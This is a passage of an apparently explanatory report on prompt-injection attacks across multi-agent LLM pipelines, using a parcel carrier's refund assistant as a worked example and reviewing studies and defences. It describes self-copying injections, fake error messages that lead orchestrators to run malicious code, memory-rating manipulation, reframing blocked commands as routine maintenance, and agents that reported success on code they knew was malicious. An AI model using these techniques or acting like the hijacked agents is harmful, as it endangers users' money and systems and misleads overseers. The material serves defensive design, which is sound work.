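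### Routes from an outsider to a payment

An attacker needs a route, which is a series of channels that starts with text he can write and ends at a model that can do what he wants. Each step along the route is a hop. A hop succeeds if the receiving model follows the attacker's instruction and, if the route continues, passes it on.

If each hop succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, an attack that needs three hops succeeds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. On these assumptions, a chain of three models is much safer than a single model that both reads the ticket and issues the refund, because the attacker would hijack the single model 30% of the time.

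Extra routes can reverse this result. A two-hop route succeeds 9% of the time, but if the attacker has five independent two-hop routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^5 ≈ 38%

That is higher than the 30% for the single model.

The number of routes can grow much faster than the number of channels. In a system of six models where every model can send messages to every other, there are 65 routes from one given model to another, counting only routes that visit no model twice. If all messages go through an orchestrator, there is only one route between any two of the other models. But the orchestrator is on all of these routes, so an attacker who hijacks it can reach any other model in one more hop.

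### Models that fail together

The 2.7% and the 38% both depend on hops being independent. They usually aren't, because developers often use the same base model for several roles. The copies get different instructions and text, but they have the same learned weaknesses. A wording that gets past the retrieval model therefore has a good chance of getting past the payment model too.

In the extreme case, the 30% of attack texts that fool the base model also fool every copy. A three-hop attack then succeeds 30% of the time, about eleven times the 2.7% obtained by multiplying the three hops' success rates. That multiplication can be badly wrong even if the copies don't behave identically. If the first hop succeeds 30% of the time, and each later hop succeeds 90% of the time once the previous hop has succeeded, the whole route succeeds about 24% of the time.

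Shared weaknesses also make extra routes less useful to the attacker, because a text that fails on one copy fails on all of them. If all the models are identical copies, the attacker's chance of success is the same as against a single model, however many hops or routes there are. An attacker with five two-hop routes then succeeds 30% of the time instead of 38%.

Different base models should be less likely to fail to the same attacks, but some attacks transfer well. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) wrote attacks that needed no adjustment for particular models, and one method worked on 17 of the 18 models they tested. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt that worked on one agent in a group chat was likely to work on the others, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because all the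 agents ran on the same small Llama model.

### How far an instruction travels

A planted instruction can disappear between models. If the retrieval model summarizes a malicious ticket as "the customer reports damage", the attacker's wording doesn't reach the orchestrator. An attack has to make each model reproduce it to pass through several of them.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested an attack that spreads from one model to the next. The injected text instructs each model to carry out a task suited to its role and then copy the whole text into its output. In their pipelines, the first model read an email, a PDF or a web page, and models in roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer then worked on the result. They paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, malware links and manipulated content), for 360 combinations, and tested data theft separately.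 They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

When all the models could read the full message history, the self-copying attack succeeded more often than a version that didn't copy itself, by 13.92% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. The exception was data theft, where the version that didn't copy itself did better by an average of 8.48% in pipelines of more than three models. Data theft required one model to read the hostile document, another to fetch the data and a third to write code that sent it out, and copying probably made this complicated task harder.

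When each model saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, and the version that didn't copy itself rarely got past two models. Summaries and narrow messages therefore stop simple injections, but an attacker who knows about the pipeline can write text that gets through them.

Triedman and colleagues put the success rate of Prompt Infection at over 80% with GPT-4o. If an attack has to get through three models independently, it must succeed against each one about 93% of the time to reach an overall rate of 80%. The models were copies of each other, so they more likely failed together.

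Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent hijacked at the start. The attack reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of ten and about 10.7 turns in a town of fifty. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of hijacked agents can at most double each turn, so reaching all ten takes at least four turns, which is close to the simulated average.

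The spread depended on the agents' memory. Before each conversation, an agent retrieved three memories, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The attack text included a request for the highest rating, which raised GPT-4o's average score for it from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without that request, the attack died out after about three turns. A parcel carrier's pipeline has fixed roles and few conversations between models, so the town is weak evidence of how quickly an attack would spread there. But it shows that planted text can influence the software that selects a model's memories.

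Qiao and colleagues gave one agent in a group chat a secret and tried to make the agent reveal it. The agent did so once, and the other two model-run agents didn't repeat the secret. The researchers ran each group-chat test only three to five times, and the single leak gave the secret only one chance to spread. A leaked secret also differs from text written to make models copy it.

### Whether models trust other models

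Inter-model trust occurs when one model accepts another's output as true or authorised without an independent check. To test for it, researchers have to compare how a model responds to the same request from different sources.

Lupinacci and colleagues compared three sources of attack on 18 models in July 2025. Each model controlled an agent with terminal access, and each attack was meant to make the agent install malware. The request came from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document.

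| Source of the request | Models that installed the malware |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The researchers conclude that models treat their peers as inherently trustworthy. The table supports that conclusion only modestly, because just one model resisted the user and then complied with another agent. The difference is somewhat bigger for documents, which three models resisted before complying with another agent. Nguyen and colleagues cite much lower figures for the same work, probably from an earlier version: 41.2% for users, 52.9% for documents and 82.4% for other agents. Attacks from another agent were the most effective in both sets, but the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on which models and prompts the researchers used.

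One possible explanation is that instruction-hierarchy training doesn't clearly rank messages from other models. The surrounding software may insert such a message where a user's message would normally go. Labelling the message doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, the attack success rate fell by only 5%.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026) studies programming agents that work with components run by other teams. The attacker controls one of these components, such as a backend service that the agent has to call, and makes it return an error message with instructions for "fixing" the problem. The component is allowed to report its own errors, but not to change files or use passwords on the agent's side. The agent can do both, and may follow the instructions in the error message.

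The researchers kept the task and the malicious text identical and changed only how the text reached the agent:

| How the text arrived | Attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In a reply to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An operator who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with hostile files would have concluded that it was nearly immune. The sender in this experiment was a service, not a language model, so the result doesn't prove that models trust other models in particular. But version D's orchestrator also receives the other models' output as replies to its own requests.

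Fu and colleagues succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 attempts (94.8%) across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages. The attacks succeeded less often against two commercial products, 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Both products blocked several attacks that named a dangerous command outright, but some of those attacks worked once the researchers described the same action as routine maintenance.

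An agent's rank may also affect whether it complies with unsafe requests. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes conversations in which agents in the lower-status role complied with another agent's unsafe requests more often than those in the higher-status role. The requests came from a collection that includes some as mild as asking for a dirty joke, so the effect may not extend to payments or malware. The result is still a reason to test version D's payment model with the exact role description the carrier plans to use, especially if it presents the model as the orchestrator's assistant.

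Neither of these 2026 studies repeats Lupinacci and colleagues' comparison of users and peers on the newest models, so it is uncertain how much more readily those models follow a peer than a user.

### Borrowed authority

In version B, the confused deputy was the assistant, which could read more than the customer could. In a pipeline, the deputy can be another model. Suppose a stranger writes in a ticket that the depot has confirmed a total loss worth $900. The retrieval model includes this claim in its summary, the policy model applies the rule for confirmed losses, and the payment model issues the refund. Each model does its own job, but together they let a stranger with no access to the refund tool trigger a refund.

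Triedman and colleagues demonstrated a more damaging version on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The user asks the system to look at a web page or file that an attacker has written to imitate an error message. According to the message, the file will open only if the system runs it as a program. The agent that reads files cannot run them, so it reports the fake error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treats the error as an ordinary obstacle and tells another agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

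The attack works because an orchestrator uses status reports to decide what to do next. A filter that looks for suspicious content in the final answer would miss the attack, since the harm happens while the system is still working on that answer.

The researchers tested several combinations of framework, model, error message and user request ten times each. When the attack began with a web page, the system ran the malicious code 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the orchestrator. Three older kinds of indirect injection almost never worked. The table compares the web attack with a direct request from the user for the same kind of harmful action, with ranges covering the different orchestrators.

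| Model | Success of a direct request | Success of the web attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58% to 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 43% to 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 14% to 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 2% to 60% |

GPT-4o never ran the code when a user openly asked for it, but usually ran it when the request looked like a technical step reported by another part of the system. Testing each model separately would therefore have missed the weakness.

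Even an agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the programming agent refused to write the malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the programming agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code.

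These results don't show that splitting the work made the systems less safe, because the researchers didn't try the fake error on a single agent with the same tools, which might have run the file too. They also used models that are now old and kept the frameworks close to their default settings, in a laboratory with no live services. Newer models may be harder to fool this way, although Fu and colleagues' results suggest that error messages remain an effective disguise. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), 31.2% of injections succeeded against a six-agent system before the researchers added defences.

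The "weak" model in the third premise is one with few permissions, not necessarily a less capable one. When Triedman and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the orchestrator and replaced the other agents with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, data theft rose from 37% to 65% through a local file but fell from 27% to 18% through a web page. A less capable model may be easier to fool but may also fail to complete the attack.

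If the orchestrator chooses its own helpers, an outsider may not need to hijack an existing model. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, agents publish "cards" that describe what they can do. Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro a choice of agents for 106 flight-booking tasks. When two cards differed mainly in tone, the models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. A malicious agent could therefore attract work by describing itself positively. Version D avoids this risk because the carrier has fixed the list of models.

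### Isolation failures

Connected models may share memory, credentials, tools or context, which a designer can miss even after checking every message between them. An isolation failure is a path through these shared resources by which a compromise in one component reaches another. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often have this structural cause, although researchers usually study them as separate attacks.

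In Version D, all four models can read and write a shared case file. If the retrieval model saves a hostile ticket there, the payment model can read it without any message from the orchestrator. A shared file connects every pair of models in both directions, so a six-model system with only 10 official channels has 30 possible connections.

Chu cites MINJA, an attack that planted entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate appears to count entries that reached the memory, not the harm they caused later. The *Pwn the Enterprise* demonstration showed that planted memories can also work in a deployed product, ChatGPT, although the memory there connected separate conversations rather than separate models.

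If all four models use one account to log in to the carrier's systems, the payment system can't identify which one requested a refund. If a software error gave the retrieval model access to the refund function, that model could issue refunds because its credential would be valid. The logs would show only the shared account, so staff couldn't easily trace the refund to the model that caused it.

The attack on Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot, crossed from one component of a deployed product to another, from the chatbot to a support agent's browser, where it stole the agent's session cookie. Because the second component was a browser, the attack did not involve one model misusing another's credential.

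Many agents can load shared "skills", packages that tell an agent how to do a particular task. Third parties often write them. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports 104 verified vulnerabilities in how 11 open-source agents handle skills. Eight of the agents had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. The flaws could let an attacker run commands, read or change files, or make the agent send requests to an address the attacker chooses.

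These are flaws that researchers found in software people use, not records of real attacks, and they concern single agents. But if several models in a pipeline load the same faulty skill, an attacker can reach all of them through it. In a laboratory test by Fu and colleagues, one compromised component similarly influenced several agents that worked independently. In another, a hijacked agent wrote the malicious text to a new file, which then influenced an agent that had started with an empty context.

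An attack can spread between models through copied conversation history. Developers often pass the full history to each model so that it understands the task. The payment model may then receive a hostile ticket word for word, even if the retrieval model's summary left the attack out. Lee and Tiwari found direct evidence for this route, a roughly 20% difference between full and partial histories, but only in pipelines they built for the experiment. The frameworks that Triedman and colleagues tested also let each agent see part of what the others had done, so the practice extends beyond one laboratory design.

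### When adding a model reduces the risk

The strongest objection to this argument is that some of the best defences against prompt injection add a model. The dual LLM pattern adds channels by using two models instead of one, but an attacker who could previously hijack the model with the refund tool can now hijack only the quarantined model, which has no tools.

Connecting models therefore doesn't always make a system easier to attack. The protection here comes from restricting what the quarantined model can output. The file-reading agent in Triedman and colleagues' experiments couldn't run code either, but the attack still succeeded because the agent could send the orchestrator a free-text report, and the orchestrator acted on it. Version C's quarantined model can answer only yes or no, so an attacker who hijacks it can't invent an error message or ask for a different payment.

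A second model can also reduce risk by checking the first, if it catches attacks that the first misses. Jing and colleagues describe several systems in which one agent inspects or challenges the others. Suppose an attack fools the working model 30% of the time and, independently, fools the checker 30% of the time. It then gets past both 9% of the time. If the checker is a copy of the working model and reads the same hostile text, the rate could be close to 30%, and the checker would add little except cost and possibly false confidence.

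The objection holds for systems that a careful designer can build, but the warning about attack surface applies to many of the systems developers actually build. Frameworks that let agents exchange free text and share parts of their history are convenient because the agents can handle situations that nobody planned for. That flexibility also let the orchestrators in Triedman and colleagues' tests respond helpfully to a fake error.

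### Free text and authority in version D

What matters in a pipeline is who may pass free text to whom, and what the receiving model can do with it. Suppose the carrier built version D so that its models exchange ordinary written messages through the orchestrator:

| Channel | What it carries | What the receiving model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to retrieval | The customer's request | Read her shipments and tickets |
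| Retrieval to orchestrator | A summary of text from customers, senders and strangers | Give work to any model |
| Orchestrator to policy | The request and the summary | Decide the refund |
| Policy to orchestrator | A decision with written reasons | Give work to any model |
| Orchestrator to payment | The decision and the reasons | Issue the refund |
| Payment to orchestrator | A status code from the payment system | Give work to any model |

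A stranger's wording in a ticket can reach the payment model because every channel along the way accepts free text. How much he can steal depends on the refund function. If the function takes the amount and card from the payment record, as in version C, he can at most trigger a refund to the customer. If it accepts an amount and card number from the payment model, he may be able to send himself $900.

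If the carrier added a fifth model to translate replies into French, and the translation went only to the customer, the stranger would gain no new route to the money. A free-text notes field that the payment model reads would give him one without adding a model.

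## Controls for pipelines of several models

To keep a planted ticket from steering version D's payment model, the carrier can assume that an attacker will hijack one of the models, and can limit what that model is able to do and pass on. This is safer than relying on more resistant models, because copies of one base model tend to fail together.

| Control | What it does in version D | Route it closes |
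|---|---|---|
| Separate privileges | Only the payment model can call the refund function | From a hijacked reader straight to an action |
| Typed messages | The retrieval model fills in fixed fields instead of writing a summary | Planted wording that travels to the next model |
| Source labels | Software records who made each claim and keeps the record at every hop | A stranger's claim that passes for the carrier's own finding |
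| Shrinking authority | A request can never permit more than the request that led to it | A weak model that borrows a strong one's powers |
| Separate memory and credentials | Each model has its own store and its own login | The shared case file and the shared account |
| Boundary checks | Software inspects each message before delivering it | False, malformed or overlong messages |
| Message monitoring | Software reports messages that don't fit the normal workflow | Detours around a model or a check |

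### Separate privileges and typed messages

Version D's retrieval model can look up records but has no refund function, so an attacker who hijacks it can't issue a refund directly. The payment system has to enforce this restriction instead of relying on the prompt.

A hijacked model that can't issue a refund itself can still send another model instructions to issue one. Typed messages make this harder by limiting what the first model can send to fields with fixed options, such as yes or no for "damage reported" and a choice from a list for "who reported it". Software rejects anything else, so the model can't pass on instructions, but an attacker can still make it send a false value.

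In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested separate privileges and structured messages on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Their attacks came from a public Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Filtering and removing duplicates left 22,899 attacks, of which 649 (2.83%) succeeded against a single GPT-5 mini agent that could both read and send email.

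They then ran those 649 attacks on three other setups. In one, the single agent had to put the email into JSON, a text format that arranges information in named fields. In another, a reader agent could only store a summary, while an actor agent could send email but saw only the summary. The third combined the two.

| Setup | Successful attacks, out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
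| JSON messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

JSON alone did worst against data theft, where 28.3% of attacks succeeded. The agent that read the hostile email could still send emails. The JSON also included a free-text summary of the email body, which could contain an instruction that strictly typed fields would have excluded.

Even with both controls, injected content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. A validator searched them for email addresses, tool-call syntax and familiar attack phrases, but Cheng and Tsao had set it only to record matches. The actor received these summaries and didn't act on the injections. The 0% result therefore depended partly on the model's resistance, although Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as structural.

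The success rate was bound to be 100% without a defence, because the researchers kept only attacks that had worked. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 may have succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second try, even with no defence. The comparison between 92 and 2 avoids this problem because both setups faced the same attacks afresh, and it is good evidence that isolation matters more than format. The difference between 2 and 0 is too small to show that JSON added anything.

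The other 22,250 attacks were not tested against the two-agent system. Cheng and Tsao estimate a rate of 0.009% across the full set by assuming that none of those attacks would have worked. No one wrote attacks specifically for this defence, such as an email designed to produce a summary that would persuade the actor.

Cheng and Tsao also don't report how often the system completed legitimate work, which matters because an actor that never sent any email would have scored 0% too.

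### Signatures and source labels

A pipeline of several models needs a way to verify where each message came from. With message signing, software attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver checks the code. This stops an outsider from passing off a message as the policy model's, and it reveals any change made in transit.

A valid signature doesn't show that the sender was acting properly. If a prompt injection in a stranger's ticket hijacks the retrieval model, the software around that model will still sign its false report, and the orchestrator may trust the report more because the signature is valid.

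Source labels address this problem by recording what the sending model had read. They extend the information-flow control of systems like FIDES from a single agent to a chain of agents. If the retrieval model reads a depot record and a stranger's email, its whole report gets the label "third party". The label stays on the report and carries over to anything another model writes after reading it.

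Ordinary software has to attach and forward the labels, since a hijacked model would leave them out. The software also has to act on them, since showing models the sender's name barely reduced attacks in Lee and Tiwari's tests. It can enforce a fixed rule, such as "no refund above $50 on a third party's word", without relying on the model's judgement.

After two or three hops, nearly everything in version D would be labeled "third party", and the rule would block honest claims too. The carrier can slow the spread of this label by having software take facts such as inspection results directly from the depot's system, without passing them through a model that also reads tickets.

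### Four defences in a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* provides the largest set of figures on these controls. It tests a pipeline that analyses companies' financial filings with six agents: an orchestrator, a retrieval agent, a code agent, an analysis agent, a compliance agent and an agent that writes the output. The researchers wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each route, they report the highest rate among the three models.

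| Category | Routes and attack success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from the user | Overriding instructions 22%, posing as the system 18%, redefining the task 16% | 19% |
| Indirect, through tool results | Retrieved documents 48%, replies from outside services 44%, altered data fields 38%, tool descriptions 42% | 43% |
| Between agents | Instructions in an agent's output 36%, long messages that crowd out the receiver's instructions 28%, imitation of system messages 34%, requests outside the normal chain 26% | 31% |
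| Through the orchestrator | Misdirected tasks 32%, corrupted combined results 28%, blocked shutdown 24% | 28% |

With 50 texts per route, small differences between routes could be due to chance. For example, the 36% for instructions in an agent's output is compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 50%. Reporting the worst of three models also raises the rates.

The researchers then added four defences. First, they signed every message and attached a record of the agents that had contributed to it. Second, a sanitiser at each boundary checked a message's structure and length, and a classifier looked for instructions. Third, they gave each agent separate privileges, limiting it to the tools for its role. Fourth, a monitor compared the messages with a map of permitted connections to detect unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps out of order.

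| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing and source records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Separate privileges | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Separate privileges look much weaker here than in Cheng and Tsao's test, probably because the two studies counted different things. Cheng and Tsao counted unauthorised emails, which an agent without the email tool can't send. In the six-agent study, attackers could also succeed by corrupting the results that one agent passed to the next, which tool limits don't prevent. The researchers in that study do report that privileges stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

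The reported drop in attack success rate from 31% to 2.8% with signing is hard to believe. The researchers say injected instructions can't forge a signature, but a hijacked agent signs its own messages, so an attack that hides instructions in its output needs no forgery. They also don't list the long messages among the attacks that signing prevents. If those still succeeded 28% of the time and the other three routes between agents never did, the average for the four would be 7%, more than double the reported rate. The source records might have helped if agents had rejected messages with an outsider's text in their history, but the paper describes no such rule.

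The total doesn't fit either. The researchers report that all four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last row of the table by the number of routes in each category gives

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The same calculation on the first row gives 31.2%, so the researchers used this method. Some of the category rates are also impossible, unless the researchers changed the number of attempts without mentioning it. With 50 texts on each of four routes, each success adds half a percentage point, so the rate for attacks between agents could be 2.5% or 3.0% but not 2.8%.

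One percentage point wouldn't change what the carrier should do. But these errors, the fixed set of attacks and the old models make the table a poor basis for ranking the defences. The 14 routes are more useful, because the carrier can use them as a checklist for its own tests.

### Authority that shrinks on delegation

When the orchestrator requests a refund through the payment model, the payment system should check who made the original request as well as which model is calling. Otherwise, a stranger who manipulates the earlier models can use all of the payment model's permissions.

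The carrier can prevent this by attaching a set of permissions to each case and letting every hop only remove some. If *A* is the set of permissions before a hop, the receiving model gets

*A*′ = *A* ∩ *D* ∩ *R*

where *D* is what the sender chooses to delegate and *R* is what the receiver's role allows. However long the chain is, the last model can do nothing that the original case didn't permit.

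The starting set of permissions comes from a grant that software creates when the customer opens a case, for example "refund the delivery fee on this parcel, up to $50, once". The customer's own permissions wouldn't be enough, because customers aren't allowed to issue refunds. The orchestrator passes the grant on as a token, a credential that the payment system checks and that expires after five minutes. A hijacked orchestrator could send the payment model a persuasive request for $900, but the payment system would still reject the call.

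*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), a post NIST published in October 2026, sets out ten principles for systems of this kind. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, involve people when the stakes are higher, and log actions in a record that the agent can't alter.

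For delegation, this means version D's payment system should identify the calling model, the customer it is acting for and the grant it is using. NIST believes that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. This fits version D, because a narrow token achieves little if a model decides whether to accept it, and a strict payment system can't help if all four models share a login. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't yet meet every tenet. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, still lists establishing delegation among the baseline requirements the agency is trying to define.

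### What MCP and A2A supply

Developers often use MCP to connect agents to tools and A2A (Agent2Agent) to connect them to other agents. Both protocols can use OAuth, a standard that lets software act with a limited token instead of a person's password.

The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued specifically for it, so a token for the carrier's shipment records wouldn't work on the carrier's payment system. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, such tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025, and the large revision of July 2026 kept the requirement.

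This doesn't settle whose behalf an agent is acting on. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), written before the July revision, points to an open request for MCP to support on-behalf-of exchange, in which a service trades a user's token for a new one that lets it act for that user. The post says companies were improvising this step. WorkOS, which sells login software, considers OAuth adequate for one such delegation but calls delegation over several hops unresolved. Version D needs at least two hops, one from the customer's case to the orchestrator and one from the orchestrator to the payment model.

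A2A defines no authorisation framework, as SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* explains, so each operator decides which agents may use which skills. Agents can sign the cards on which they describe themselves, but a malicious agent can also sign a flattering card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that a valid signature doesn't prove an agent safe or reliable.

Source labels can also be missing or impossible to verify when a message comes from another company's agent. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents collaborate without revealing their plans or tools. If a merchant's agent told version D that a parcel had arrived damaged, the carrier couldn't see whether the claim came from a warehouse scan or a stranger's email. The protocol allows extensions, so the merchant could send a label, but the carrier would have to trust that it was accurate. The carrier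 should label everything from another company's agent "third party" and check it against its own records.

Version D is easier because one company, the carrier, runs all four models. It can issue its own tokens and labels without waiting for either protocol.

### Separation of duties

Even a narrow permission is risky if the same model can both request and approve its use. Accountants have long applied separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both propose and approve a payment.

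*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies separation of duties to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. (This is a different Jing from the one who led the survey on isolation.) A planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor rechecks the approval before carrying out the action, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can submit a typed request with an operation from a fixed list, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command.

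Jing assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and started each test with the harmful action. That suits a pipeline well, because it measures what happens after a hijack. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden command:

| Setup | Disguised commands that got through |
|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% |
| Rules that examine the command text | 43.6% |
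| Full separation of roles | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox accounts for the last 23 points of the drop in successful attacks. Almost a third of the attacks still worked after the roles were separated, because the rules couldn't match every way of writing a forbidden path. A refund function with three typed inputs gives an attacker far fewer ways to disguise a forbidden action than a Windows command line does.

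The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing tested the real one, 5 of 66 commands took effect, or 7.6%. But none of them was among the five the simulation had predicted, so the close match between the rates is partly luck.

The tests of approvals are more directly useful for version D. At first, an approval covered only the description of an action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then swap it for another. Tying the approval to the file's exact contents and checking it again before execution raised the share of these attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In one version, approvals could also be reused. Making them single-use raised the share of replays blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

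In version D, an approval should therefore name the parcel, the amount and the card, and be valid for only one refund. If it could be reused, an attacker could turn one legitimate $50 refund into twenty.

Jing also prompted three recent models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, to do the gate's job. They let through 90% to 100% of the disguised commands in a smaller sample. That comparison is harsh, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as allowing the action, reasoning that an agent without human supervision would approve its own request.

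The same problem can return in a pipeline. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can defeat the separation "by routing through each other". The study leaves out agents that collude. Version D's orchestrator talks to every other model, so a hijacked orchestrator could ask the policy model for a favourable decision and present it to the payment model as independent approval. This may not be difficult if all the models are copies of the same model. The approver should therefore be ordinary software or a member of staff, not another model.

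### Separate memory and credentials

Version D's shared case file removes much of the protection these controls provide, because a hijacked retrieval model that can't send sentences to the payment model can still write them in the file. The carrier should replace the file with separate stores. Only the retrieval model should be able to read its notes, and the payment model should see only the approved case record, which software writes from typed fields.

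Jing and colleagues argue in their survey that recovery becomes much harder once an attack involves shared memory. If four models have read and rewritten the same file, staff can't easily tell which entries to trust. If each model has its own store, staff can delete one model's notes and let the others continue.

Each model also needs its own credential, so that staff can revoke one without stopping the whole assistant. NIST says many of the identity problems that agents raise have existed in the field for decades, and shared accounts are an old example.

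The models will still need a common log. In Jing's separation-of-duties tests, the log silently lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. An operator who moves from one agent to several could therefore lose evidence without noticing. In the same tests, a file lock eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

### Delay, lost context and engineering

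Delay is the smallest drawback of these controls. In the six-agent system, signing took 3 milliseconds per message and sanitising took 12, which added 225 milliseconds to a 15-message task that otherwise took 4.8 seconds. Fixed rules also use no tokens, whereas Jing's prompted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

False alarms add up faster. The six-agent sanitiser wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a task with 15 messages has a

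1 − (1 − 0.023)^15 ≈ 29%

chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm stopped the task, nearly a third of honest customers would be waiting for staff. A classifier makes sense only where free text remains, and a flagged message should lose the right to trigger a refund before it loses the right to an answer.

Strict limits also block legitimate work. Jing's system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), largely because the sandbox allowed changes in fewer places than the policy did. Version D would have the same fault if the policy model could approve refunds of $50 but the payment system capped them at $40.

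Typed messages lose context. Suppose a customer writes that the box was crushed but the vase inside is fine, and she only wants a new box so that she can give the vase as a present. The message "Damage reported: yes" would probably get her a refund she didn't ask for. The carrier can add a field for what the customer wants, with "something else" as one of the choices, and send cases marked "something else" to staff. Developers will have to keep adding fields like this as customers raise new kinds of complaints.

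The engineering is the largest burden, and careful design doesn't guarantee that the result works. Jing's gate and its supporting code came to 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, and running the benchmark revealed four defects that design review had missed. One defect made part of the system refuse everything, which looked like strict security. The carrier should test version D with real calls against dummy accounts and check that no money moves.

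### An injected ticket in version D

A stranger emails the carrier about a customer's parcel, and software attaches his message to her ticket. He claims the depot has confirmed a total loss worth $900, asks for the money to be paid to his own card, and tells any model that reads the message to pass it on. The customer then asks for her delivery fee back because the box arrived crushed.

The table traces an attack towards the payment model after the attacker's message has completely hijacked the retrieval model. Each row covers the case where the attacker has got past the rows above it.

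| Where the attack is | What the attacker tries | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval model | Issue the refund directly | Separate privileges: the payment system rejects this model's credential |
| Case file | Leave instructions for the payment model | Separate memory: the payment model can't read the retrieval model's notes |
| Message to the orchestrator | Pass on the instructions | Typed messages: no field accepts them |
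| The same message | Report a confirmed total loss | Boundary check: software finds no such inspection in the depot's records |
| Policy model | Get $900 approved on the strength of the email | Source label: a third party's claim can't support a refund above $50 |
| Orchestrator | Skip the policy model and go straight to payment | Monitoring: software holds the message, because no decision came before it |
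| Payment model | Send $900 to the stranger's card | Shrinking authority: the grant covers one delivery fee, on the original card |
| Payment system | Repeat the $50 refund | Single-use approval: the second call fails |

Signatures don't appear in the table because the stranger never needs to forge a message. They would matter if he had broken into the carrier's network and could write to the channels himself.

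The hijacked retrieval model can still report damage that didn't happen. Here the customer did receive a crushed box, so she would get her delivery fee back either way. In other cases the carrier might pay up to $50 to a customer who wasn't owed it. The stranger would gain nothing from this unless he was working with the customer. The daily caps from version C limit that kind of fraud.

If the carrier can't build all the controls at once, it should start with the refund function, the separate credentials and the grant, because they protect the money even when every model has failed. Typed messages and separate memory come next. Source labels take the most work, and the carrier can postpone them if staff approve every refund that relies on anything other than the carrier's own records.

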